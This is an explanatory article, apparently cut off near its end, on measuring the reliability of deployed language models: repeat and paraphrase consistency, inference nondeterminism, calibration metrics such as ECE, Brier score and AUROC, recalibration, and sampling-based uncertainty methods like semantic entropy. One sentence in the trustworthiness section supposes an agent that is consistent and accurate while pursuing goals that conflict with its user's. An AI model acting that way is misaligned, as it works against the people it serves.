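# Measuring the Reliability and Trustworthiness of Deployed Foundation Models, and the Place of Consistency Among the Measures

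## What does it mean for a deployed model to be reliable?

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains on a broad body of data and that other people then use for many purposes. Examples include the GPT, Claude and Gemini models behind current chatbots and coding assistants. Most foundation models are large language models (LLMs), which take in text and produce text. A model is deployed once somebody starts to act on its outputs, such as when a clerk sends a letter or an airline pays a refund based on them. Ground truth, the known right answer used to grade an output, is usually missing by then because people mostly ask a model things they have not already worked out. Researchers have built many measures of how far people can depend on a deployed model. Some need graded answers, but others, most notably consistency, can be calculated from the outputs alone.

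Suppose two systems each get about 80 out of 100 questions right in a single run of a test. System A always fails on the same 20 questions, while System B fails at random, with a 20% chance of error on every question in every run. Repeating the test five times shows the difference. A gets the same 80 questions right each time, while B gets about 80 right each time but only about 33 right in all five runs (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). Taking the majority answer out of five raises B's score to about 94% but leaves A's at 80%.

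Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use this contrast to argue that accuracy alone is not an adequate measure for AI agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a browser or a database. They prefer A because it fails on a fixed set of tasks, so an engineer can debug those tasks or keep the system away from them. That is fair, but it assumes that somebody has identified those tasks, which requires ground truth. Without ground truth, B is preferable because its errors show up as disagreement between runs, while A repeats its errors in every run and so looks flawless.

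### Reliability, safety and trustworthiness

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Computing that probability requires specifying what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face and what range of conditions the guarantee covers. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet specify any of these for AI agents, because an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, it may encounter any web page or request, and the software around it keeps changing. They therefore use a working definition with four measurable parts (consistency, robustness, predictability and bounded harm), which they present as a first step towards the engineers' definition.

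Reliability in this looser sense is how repeatably a deployed system does its task, how well it holds up under varied conditions, and how well people can foresee its failures. Authors disagree about whether it includes accuracy. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats plain factual error as a reliability problem. Rabanser's group separates accuracy from reliability. *New Paper*, a blog post on the group's work by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, describes accuracy as how often a system fails and reliability as how it fails.

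Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate system would also be consistent, but they deny that this makes less accurate systems reliable automatically. In the blog post they estimate, from judgement rather than experiment, that unpredictable failures would stop mattering for high-stakes autonomous work somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy. They doubt that agents built on LLMs are on course to reach that level.

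The meaning of "safety" varies even more. Rabanser and colleagues use it narrowly to mean limited damage when an ordinary task goes wrong, such as a deleted file or a mistaken charge. Much other work on AI safety studies whether a model complies with harmful requests. Trustworthiness is the broadest of these terms, covering safety, fairness, privacy, honesty and whatever else would justify relying on a system. A reliable system can still be untrustworthy. For example, an agent could be consistent, robust and accurate about its own limits while pursuing goals that conflict with what its user wants.

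### One answer or the whole system

A nurse deciding whether to trust a dosage the system displays needs a different measure of reliability from a hospital purchasing department deciding whether to install it.

The nurse needs a confidence score, a number that is meant to be higher when an answer is more likely to be right. The purchasing department needs figures for the system as a whole, such as its accuracy or the share of tasks on which it succeeds every time. Rabanser and colleagues suggest, for example, that a company could require a minimum level of consistency before moving a customer-service agent from a sandboxed pilot into production. Such figures do little for the nurse, because even if the system is right 95% of the time, she cannot tell whether this dosage falls in the other 5%.

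Confidence scores also depend on ground truth, even when none is needed at the moment of use. A score deserves attention only after someone has graded many scored answers and checked that high scores go with right answers.

Consistency can be measured on a single question, for example by checking whether ten answers to it agree, or across the whole system, for example by averaging agreement over 500 questions. A system with high average agreement may still give very different answers when asked one particular question repeatedly.

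### Why the same question can get different answers

An LLM writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding procedure picks one, usually by sampling, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Liu and colleagues give this product as the basic confidence score for generated text.

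Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly sampling favors the more probable tokens. It raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescales the results to sum to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 changes them to roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches one, so identical inputs ought to give identical outputs.

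A deployed model often gives different answers to the same request, even with random sampling turned off. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He traced the main cause to batch size. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size changes the order in which the server adds numbers, and the order affects the result because computers store numbers with limited precision. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. One user's answer can therefore vary with how many other people are sending requests. He showed that the computations in question repeat exactly when the server handles exactly the same set of requests. Many engineers had instead blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order.

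Horace He's test sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to a large open model from the Qwen family. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 texts matched. The fix slows the model down. In a separate trial with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42, even with an improved version of the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, an open-source program for running models.

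This experiment shows that a model can become perfectly repeatable without becoming more knowledgeable. The new routines added nothing to what the model knew about Feynman, and a mistake in the one remaining text would have appeared 1,000 times. A difference in wording may also mean little, since Queens is part of New York City and both continuations are true.

How much the server effect matters depends on the model and the task. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports distinct outputs at temperature zero in about 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b, both small and now old models. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text, so deliberate sampling causes far more variation than rounding noise does. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the noise in token probabilities and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1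 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where the choice of token was already uncertain.

Small differences can grow more in reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, rounding differences in early tokens can lead such a model to a different chain of thought and change its accuracy. But the result often stays the same. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an economist sent DeepSeek's R1 the same prompt twice and got the same correct answer by two derivations that differed token by token. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 had a success rate close to 96% in each of three runs on one task.

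### What an outsider can see

A tester can have one of three levels of access to a model. With access to the internal states (the weights and the activations inside the network), the tester can run almost any test. With token probabilities, the tester can see how close in probability the top two candidate tokens were at each step. Methods that need only the model's text outputs are called black-box methods. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses only two levels, grouping token probabilities with internal states. A separate middle level is still useful because some commercial services have returned token probabilities without giving access to internal states.

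That middle level has been shrinking. Companies sell access to closed models through an API, an interface to which a customer's program sends requests. In the OpenAI user forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a customer quotes the API's error message that token probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", although GPT-5.1 did return some. Another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, dates the restriction to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. These are users' reports, but the quoted error message is hard to interpret any other way.

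Users have also been losing control of the temperature setting. GPT-5 does not offer it. According to DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model, quoted in *Wrong and More Confident*, setting a temperature causes no error and has no effect. OpenRouter, which resells many companies' models, tells customers that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting. Rabanser and colleagues set temperature to zero where they could, but had to leave their reasoning models at the providers' defaults.

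Outsiders also do not know what those defaults are. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) queried six commercial services 200 times each on 1 September 2026 and had to record the decoding settings of all six as unknown. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) warns that providers may also update a model or replace server software without notice; its remedy is to run the methods being compared on the same day. A buyer or outside auditor of a closed model therefore cannot tell from the text how much of the variation between repeated answers comes from deliberate sampling, from server noise, or perhaps from a change of version.

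### Four kinds of consistency

Consistency is what such an auditor can still measure. The word covers four different tests, which vary different things.

| Kind | What the tester changes | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat consistency | Nothing: the identical input runs again | An airline's agent approves a refund in three runs and denies it in two |
| Paraphrase consistency | The wording, with the meaning kept | A travel agent books the right flight for "Friday morning" and the wrong one for "Friday AM" |
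| Logical consistency | The question, to one whose answer has a known logical relation to the first | A model answers that a lease ends in March, and also that it is still in force in May |
| Cross-model agreement | The model | One model gives a drug's daily limit as 3 grams, another as 4 |

The refund and flight examples come from Rabanser and colleagues. All four kinds of consistency can be tested without knowing the right answer. Repeat consistency is the easiest to test, because it only requires running the input again. For paraphrases, someone has to check that the meaning stayed the same, and for logical consistency, someone has to know how the questions are related.

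Measuring repeat consistency requires deciding when two answers count as the same. This is trivial for multiple-choice questions, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes, because the answer is a single letter. For free text, evaluators have to decide which differences matter. For agents, Rabanser and colleagues check whether the agent succeeds on every attempt or fails on every attempt. That version of repeat consistency does need ground truth, because somebody has to grade each run.

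Researchers use "self-consistency" for both a procedure and a property, which causes confusion. Suppose a model is asked ten times for the capital of Australia and answers Canberra six times and Sydney four times. The procedure, unambiguously called "self-consistency voting", returns the most common answer, Canberra. The property is the degree of agreement, here 6 out of 10, and can be called the "agreement rate". Researchers mean the procedure when they say that self-consistency improves accuracy, and the property when they say that a model's self-consistency is high. A model with a high agreement rate may still be wrong.

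### Two sources of uncertainty

A model's answers can disagree because the question is ambiguous, which is not the model's fault. Liu and colleagues give the example "What is the capital of this country?" Even a perfect model could not settle on one answer if the country is not specified. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Uncertainty is epistemic when the question has a definite answer that the model did not learn. More training data or a document search can reduce it, but resolving an ambiguous question requires asking the user what they meant.

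Both surveys find the split too coarse for language models. Ou and colleagues prefer to trace variation to its source in the input, the model's parameters, the token probabilities or the decoding procedure. They add that the two classical kinds mix as the text gets longer and become hard to separate. The criticism is sound for diagnosis, but the older distinction still matters when deciding how to respond to a scattered set of answers, since searching documents will not fix a vague question.

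Liu and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty, which applies to a question, from confidence, which applies to a particular answer. If a model answers Paris in nine samples out of ten and Lyon in the other, uncertainty about the question is low, but a user who receives Lyon has an answer that deserves little confidence. This happens in ordinary use because deployed models usually sample their answers.

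Liu and colleagues describe one way to investigate whether a model's scattered answers come from an ambiguous question or from the model itself. Their method generates several clarified versions of the question, collects answers to each, and measures how much of the disagreement comes from differences between the clarifications. Disagreement that remains among answers to a single clarified version suggests that the model is the source.

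## How is a model's confidence checked against its results?

Once somebody has graded a set of answers that have confidence scores, a tester can check the scores for calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the scores match the results, so 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. A model can have one without the other, and the common measures differ mainly in which of the two they reflect.

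Glenn Brier proposed one of these measures in 1950 to check weather forecasts. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the neural networks of their day were overconfident, although networks from a decade earlier had been well calibrated. In one 110-layer network that sorted small pictures into 100 classes, confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 16.5 percentage points. Adding layers tended to make calibration worse even when it reduced errors. Guo and colleagues suggest that this may happen because training keeps pushing probabilities towards 1 after a network already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly.

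### Calibration and the reliability diagram

Guo and colleagues call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p between 0 and 1,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

The vertical bar means "given that". The probability is over all the questions the model might receive, so calibration describes a set of answers, not a single answer.

A finite test can only estimate how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A confidence score can take any value, so a test may contain just one answer with a confidence of 0.8137, and that answer is either right or wrong. Testers therefore sort answers into bins, such as all those with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. A reliability diagram plots accuracy on the vertical axis against confidence on the horizontal axis. A perfectly calibrated model's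 points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few answers.

### Two models with ten answers each

Suppose Model A answers ten questions. It gives five answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets four of them right, and it gives the other five a confidence of 0.6 and gets two right. Model B gives all ten of its answers a confidence of 0.6 and also gets six right, so the models are equally accurate.

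Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the reliability diagram into one number by averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₖ is the number in bin k, and accₖ and confₖ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Model A has a gap of 0.1 in one half of its answers and 0.2 in the other half, so its ECE is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. All of Model B's answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so its ECE is 0. Testers can report the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin (0.2 for Model A), when a single badly calibrated region would be dangerous.

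The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Princeton University's *Methodology*, the documentation for an audit of AI agents, counts a tie as half. Model A's six right and four wrong answers form 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 2, and the two tie in 10, so Model A's AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71. All of Model B's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as for random scores.

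Model B is therefore perfectly calibrated but cannot single out any of its errors. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this degenerate case as a reason to report ECE and AUROC together. Someone using Model A could have a colleague check the five answers with a confidence of 0.6 and catch three of the four mistakes, while Model B's confidence scores give no basis for choosing which answers to check.

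Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, nevertheless consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration because it ignores the values of the scores. A model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps the same AUROC. This is a defect if somebody uses the confidence value itself, for instance to weigh a 10% chance of error against the harm of a wrong dose. But only the ranking matters for deciding which answers a person should check first, and Model B's perfect ECE doesn't help with that.

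### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and result:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score measures how closely a model's confidence matches its results. It is the average of (pᵢ − yᵢ)² over all answers, where pᵢ is the model's confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 0.9 confidence adds 0.81 to the sum before averaging, while a right answer given with the same confidence adds 0.01. Lower scores are better, so Model A, at 0.225, does slightly better than Model B, at 0.24.

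Statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule because a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Suppose an answer has a probability q of being right and the model reports p. The expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals q. If q is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1. Without the squaring, the penalty would be the absolute difference between confidence and result, and its expected value would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1, so the model would score better by exaggerating its confidence.

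ECE is not a proper scoring rule. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can push its ECE towards zero by giving its overall accuracy as the confidence in every answer, even if it has good information about which answers are doubtful.

The Brier score combines the two terms of the expected penalty. If q is the share of right answers at each confidence level p, the average of (p − q)² measures miscalibration. The average of q(1 − q), called refinement, measures how mixed right and wrong answers are at each level. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), Ferrer and Ramos showed that every strictly proper scoring rule splits into a calibration part and a refinement part.

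| | ECE | Brier score | Calibration part | Refinement part | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

Model A has a slightly better Brier score because its better sorting of successes from failures outweighs its overconfidence. But the Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing the accuracy. An agent that succeeds on 95% of its tasks and always reports 0.95 has a Brier score of 0.0475, far better than Model A's, although its confidence is as uninformative as Model B's. Princeton University uses one minus the Brier score as its overall measure of an agent's predictability and reports calibration and AUROC beside it. Readers need those extra figures because an agent can get a good overall score on easy tasks even if it cannot predict which ones it will fail.

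### How bins and sample size change the result

ECE depends on where the tester draws the bins. Suppose a model gives ten answers with a confidence of 0.85, all correct, and ten with a confidence of 0.95, of which only eight are correct. With bins 0.1 wide, each group has a gap of 0.15, so the ECE is 0.15. With bins 0.2 wide, both groups fall into the same bin, and the first group's underconfidence cancels the second's overconfidence. Average confidence and accuracy are then both 0.9, so the ECE is 0.

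The choice of bins has a large effect on ECE for current language models. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked models for a confidence from 0 to 100 along with each answer. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, ECE was 0.082 with 10 equal-width bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. With 10 bins that each held the same number of answers, it was 0.051. All four figures come from the same answers and confidences. They differ partly because the models used few of the available values. Across three datasets, GPT-5.2 gave one of its three most common values in 85% of cases, which left most of the equal-width bins empty or nearly empty.

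A buyer comparing figures from two vendors could easily rank the models wrongly if the vendors used different binning rules. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model in the same experiment, had an ECE of 0.078 with equally filled bins, which looks better than GPT-5.2's 0.082 with equal-width bins. But GPT-5.2 was better calibrated when either rule was applied to both models. Comparisons under one rule seem to be fairly safe. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) computed the ECE of one model under five binning rules and got values from 0.133 to 0.156, but the ranking of two methods for correcting the model's confidence was the same under all five.

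Small samples cause a different error. Suppose a bin holds 20 answers from a perfectly calibrated model, all with a confidence of 0.8. On average 16 will be right, but chance will often make it 14 or 18, and the typical gap between confidence and accuracy is about 7 percentage points. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so these chance errors add up instead of cancelling. With 2,000 answers in the bin, the typical gap falls to about 0.7 points.

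Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this effect by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 answers and 15 bins in each simulation. ECE was systematically large even though the true calibration error was zero. They found that bins with equal numbers of answers gave less biased results and that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. Their method adds bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) applies this method to language models.

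In the toy example in *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), sorting nine answers into ten bins instead of five leaves half the bins empty. More data helps, but no method removes the problem entirely. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) states that no estimator can reliably recover the squared version of ECE without assumptions about how accuracy varies with confidence. The tester has to assume that answers given with 0.81 and 0.82 confidence are about equally likely to be correct, since there may be only one of each. An ECE of 0.03 on a few hundred answers is therefore weak evidence that a model is miscalibrated.

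### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration adjusts confidence scores after training, using graded answers that the tester set aside. Platt scaling converts each score to log-odds (the logarithm of p divided by 1 − p), multiplies it by one number, adds another, and converts the result back. The tester picks the two numbers that best fit the graded answers. For Model A, subtracting 0.81 from the log-odds turns 0.9 into 0.8 and 0.6 into 0.4. Its ECE falls to 0 and its Brier score falls to 0.20, which is the refinement part alone. Its AUROC remains 0.71 because the scores still rank the answers in the same order.

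Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, the same temperature used in sampling. The tester sets it so that the model's probabilities fit the graded answers. The most probable option stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Guo and colleagues used this method to reduce the ECE of their 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. More flexible methods sometimes did worse. One with thousands of adjustable numbers raised the same network's ECE to 25.5% because it fitted chance patterns in a small set of graded examples.

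Temperature scaling adjusts confidence with a single number, so it cannot correct every pattern of error. If the confidence is simply a probability of being right, a higher temperature only moves it towards 0.5, so it cannot lower Model A's 0.6 to the 0.4 that would match its results. The best-fitting temperature, about 1.8, leaves Model A with an ECE of about 0.09. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* reports a similar partial success, with ECE falling from 0.143 to 0.073. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses temperature scaling to correct for general over- or underconfidence and so reveal differences between models that this bias would hide.

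Recalibration cannot add discrimination that a model's scores lack. Platt scaling with a positive multiplier never changes the order of the scores. Temperature scaling over several answer options can slightly change how questions rank by confidence. For example, if one question has two options at 0.50 each and another has three at 0.57, 0.22 and 0.21, a temperature of 2 leaves the first question's top probability at 0.50 but lowers the second's to 0.45. This reordering is a side effect of the arithmetic and adds no information about which answer is right. Neither method would help Model B, because all ten of its answers have the same score and would still share one score afterwards.

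### Grading free text

This section has so far assumed that answers are graded correctly. That is reasonable for multiple-choice questions, but a free-text answer can be right in many wordings, so evaluators use an automatic grader that compares it with a reference answer. Liu and colleagues call such a grader a correctness function and warn that the choice of function strongly affects the conclusions of an experiment on confidence.

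Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested eight confidence methods with seven graders on four question sets and four small models. Changing only the grader changed which methods scored best.

Random grading errors cannot explain that. If a grader's mistakes are unrelated to the confidence scores, they pull every AUROC towards 0.5 in the same proportion. Suppose 90% of its "right" verdicts and 90% of its "wrong" verdicts are correct. By Santilli and colleagues' formula, true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 would be measured as 0.74 and 0.66, which are too low but in the same order. The order can change when the same feature of an answer affects both its confidence score and its grade.

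Answer length can distort this check because it affects both confidence and grades. The probability of a whole answer is a product of token probabilities, so it tends to shrink as the answer grows. A popular grading metric, ROUGE-L F1, is based on how many words an answer shares with the reference, in order, and extra words lower the score. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29, below the 0.5 that many studies require for a pass. A long correct answer therefore gets both low confidence and a failing grade, and the confidence method appears to have caught an error. In the experiments, counting the words or characters in an answer looked like a competitive confidence method under graders of this kind, but it came last when another language model did the grading.

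People also graded 450 answers, four people to each answer, and the language-model graders agreed with them best. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend language-model graders, but only after checking them against human grades on the task they will be used for. They add that using the same model to grade answers and to produce confidence scores could again make the errors in the grades match the errors in the scores. The experiments covered one-sentence answers to factual questions, and long reports and summaries are harder to grade.

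### Where the confidence and the grades come from

ECE, the Brier score and AUROC all require a confidence score and a grade for each answer. Most benchmarks with short answers already provide the grade and could easily provide the confidence, so Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that developers could report calibration immediately. They found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They describe this review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. For now, a buyer who wants calibration figures will probably have to produce them.

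Checking a model's confidence against its results requires ground truth for at least a sample of the answers. The measures used for this evaluate a confidence score that has to be obtained separately, such as from token probabilities, a number the model writes on request, or the agreement rate among repeated answers.

An agreement rate must be checked against results like any other score, because six matching answers out of ten do not imply a 60% chance of being right. System A, which repeats the same 20 errors in every run of a 100-question test, has an agreement rate of 1 on every question, so its ECE is 0.20 and its AUROC is 0.5. Replacing every 1 with 0.8 would lower the ECE to 0, but the scores still wouldn't help identify the 20 wrong answers.

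## How is agreement between repeated answers turned into a measure of uncertainty?

Suppose someone asks a model ten times which town hosted the 1936 Winter Olympics. The model answers Garmisch-Partenkirchen, which is right, six times, Berlin, which hosted the Summer Games that year, three times, and St. Moritz once. Researchers have devised many ways to turn such a set of answers into a confidence score. The methods differ in how they decide that two answers match and how they treat the minority answers, but all of them assume that more frequent answers are more likely to be right.

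### Self-consistency voting

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency voting in 2022 to get better answers to problems that a model reasons through in writing. The tester samples several written solutions and takes a vote over only their final answers. The method relies on different lines of reasoning being able to reach the same right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. In the Olympics example, the vote returns Garmisch-Partenkirchen with an agreement rate of 0.6, and the tester needs only the model's text to get both the answer and the rate.

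Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, ran a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, with one sample per question and again with five. Accuracy rose from 65% to 78% with five samples on GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems, but stayed at 50% on TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions. That fits the idea behind voting, which can correct an occasional arithmetic slip but can't supply a fact the model lacks. The size of the arithmetic gain is less certain, because the five-sample run covered about half as many problems and another one-sample run in the same experiments reached 69%.

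Plain voting compares exact strings, as Oh and Lee note, so it suits numbers and multiple-choice letters. It would count "Garmisch-Partenkirchen" and "The Games took place in Garmisch-Partenkirchen" as different answers. Oh and Lee add that two existing methods that extend voting to long answers lose accuracy on short ones.

### Checking a long answer sentence by sentence

A model asked twice for a 200-word biography will almost never write the same text, and a single biography may contain nine true sentences and one false one. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) therefore scores each sentence separately. The tester takes one answer, draws further samples with the same prompt, and compares every sentence of the first answer with every sample. A second model can make these comparisons using natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts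 it, or does neither.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, define the NLI version's score for a sentence as its average probability of contradiction over the M samples:

U(sentence) = (1/M) Σ P(sample i contradicts the sentence)

Suppose a sentence dates a chemist's prize to 1987, and the NLI model gives probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 that each of five samples contradicts it. The sentence's score is the average, 0.57, so the date needs checking.

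The formula uses the NLI model's scores for contradiction and entailment but drops its score for "neither". If a sample doesn't mention the prize, "neither" is the right verdict, but the formula still divides the whole probability between the other two options. A true but obscure detail that most samples omit can therefore get a more or less arbitrary score. Later methods for long text work with smaller units. One variant of LUQ first breaks each response into single facts. Another method links each claim to the responses that support it and assigns the most confidence to the claims most central in that network.

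SelfCheckGPT needs only outputs from the model under test. The NLI model reads finished text, so the tester can run it on closed models.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, groups answers by meaning and then measures how widely they spread over the groups. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. Queens and New York City, the two birthplaces in the Feynman test, would therefore fall into separate groups, because being born in Queens entails being born in New York City but not the reverse.

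If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, then

semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

The groups of 6, 3 and 1 in the Olympics example contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23 to the entropy, which totals about 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). If all ten answers had the same meaning, the agreement rate would be 1 and the entropy 0. The entropy reaches 2.30, its maximum for ten samples, when every answer has a different meaning.

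The first version of semantic entropy needed token probabilities because it added up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group instead of counting the answers. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists it among the methods that need more than outputs. Farquhar and colleagues presented semantic entropy to a wider audience in *Nature* in 2024. Wang and Zhang cite that paper and use the version that only counts answers.

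Grouping requires a yes-or-no decision about whether each pair of answers matches, and a trained NLI model may give inconsistent results. The model may match the first answer with the second, and the second with the third, but not the first with the third. The groups then depend on the order in which a program compares the answers. Long answers make this problem worse because they often agree on some points and differ on others.

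### Replacing groups with pairwise similarity

Graph and kernel measures replace the yes-or-no decision with a similarity between 0 and 1 for each pair of answers, such as the NLI model's probability of entailment averaged over both directions. The answers form a network in which more similar answers have stronger links. In 2023, Lin and colleagues proposed three measures of such a network, all of which can be computed from outputs alone.

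The degree measure is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs, including each answer paired with itself, which has a similarity of 1. If similarities are 1 within a group and 0 between groups, the Olympics example has 6² + 3² + 1² = 46 matching pairs out of 100, so its degree uncertainty is 0.54.

The eigenvalue measure estimates the number of groups. It adds up max(0, 1 − λ) over the eigenvalues λ of the normalized graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the network is connected. With clean groups, one eigenvalue per group is 0 and the rest are 1, so the sum equals the number of groups. With partial similarities, the sum can be a fraction such as 2.4. The third measure, eccentricity, uses the same matrix to place the answers as points in space and takes their average distance from the center.

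| Measure | Ten identical answers | Groups of 6, 3, 1 | Groups of 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Ten different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 0.90 | 1.23 | 2.30 |
| Degree measure | 0 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Eigenvalue measure | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |

The agreement rate does not depend on how the minority answers are distributed, and the eigenvalue measure does not depend on the size of the groups. Entropy and the degree measure depend on both. They assign more uncertainty to the scattered minority in the fourth column than to the three votes for Berlin, which is debatable because a single strong rival is more likely to overturn the vote than four scattered answers.

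Kernel language entropy, from 2024, gives a pair of answers full weight for entailment and half weight when neither answer entails or contradicts the other. It then spreads similarity through the network of answers, so that two answers count as related if both resemble a third. This produces a matrix whose eigenvalues sum to 1. The measure applies the entropy formula to those eigenvalues instead of to the share of answers in each group.

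Wang and Zhang compared eleven methods of this kind, using five samples per question, on four models from 2025, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions came from TriviaQA and two other sets, one whose questions require combining several facts and one of conversations about a passage. SelfCheckGPT had the highest average AUROC, 0.783, followed by the degree measure at 0.782 and kernel language entropy at 0.781. The count version of semantic entropy was second to last at 0.761. These gaps are small compared with the differences between models and question sets, across which SelfCheckGPT's score ranged from 0.722 to 0.844.

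The low rank of semantic entropy may partly reflect the number of samples. Five answers can form only seven combinations of group sizes, so semantic entropy can take only seven values and many questions tie. Pairwise similarities give finer scores. Wang and Zhang found that NLI measures generally beat those based on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts on similar subjects close together. They suggest that embeddings miss the details that decide correctness, such as the difference between "born in 1931" and "born in 1941". Semantic entropy uses NLI but scored 0.765, below the simplest embedding measure.

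Semantic entropy scores the question, while SelfCheckGPT scores a particular answer. Wang and Zhang graded an answer from a separate run at a temperature of 0.1. If that run had returned Berlin, semantic entropy would still be 0.90. SelfCheckGPT would compare Berlin with the ten samples and, with perfect NLI, give it a contradiction score of 0.7, compared with 0.4 for Garmisch-Partenkirchen.

### The consistency hypothesis

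Xiao and colleagues call the assumption behind all these methods the consistency hypothesis, and they tested three versions of it:

- A right answer resembles the other right answers to the same question more than a wrong answer does.
- Right answers resemble each other more than wrong answers resemble each other.
- A right answer resembles the other answers, right or wrong, more than a wrong answer does.

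Only the last version, Sim-Any, can guide a confidence score once a model is deployed, because the other two require knowing which answers are right.

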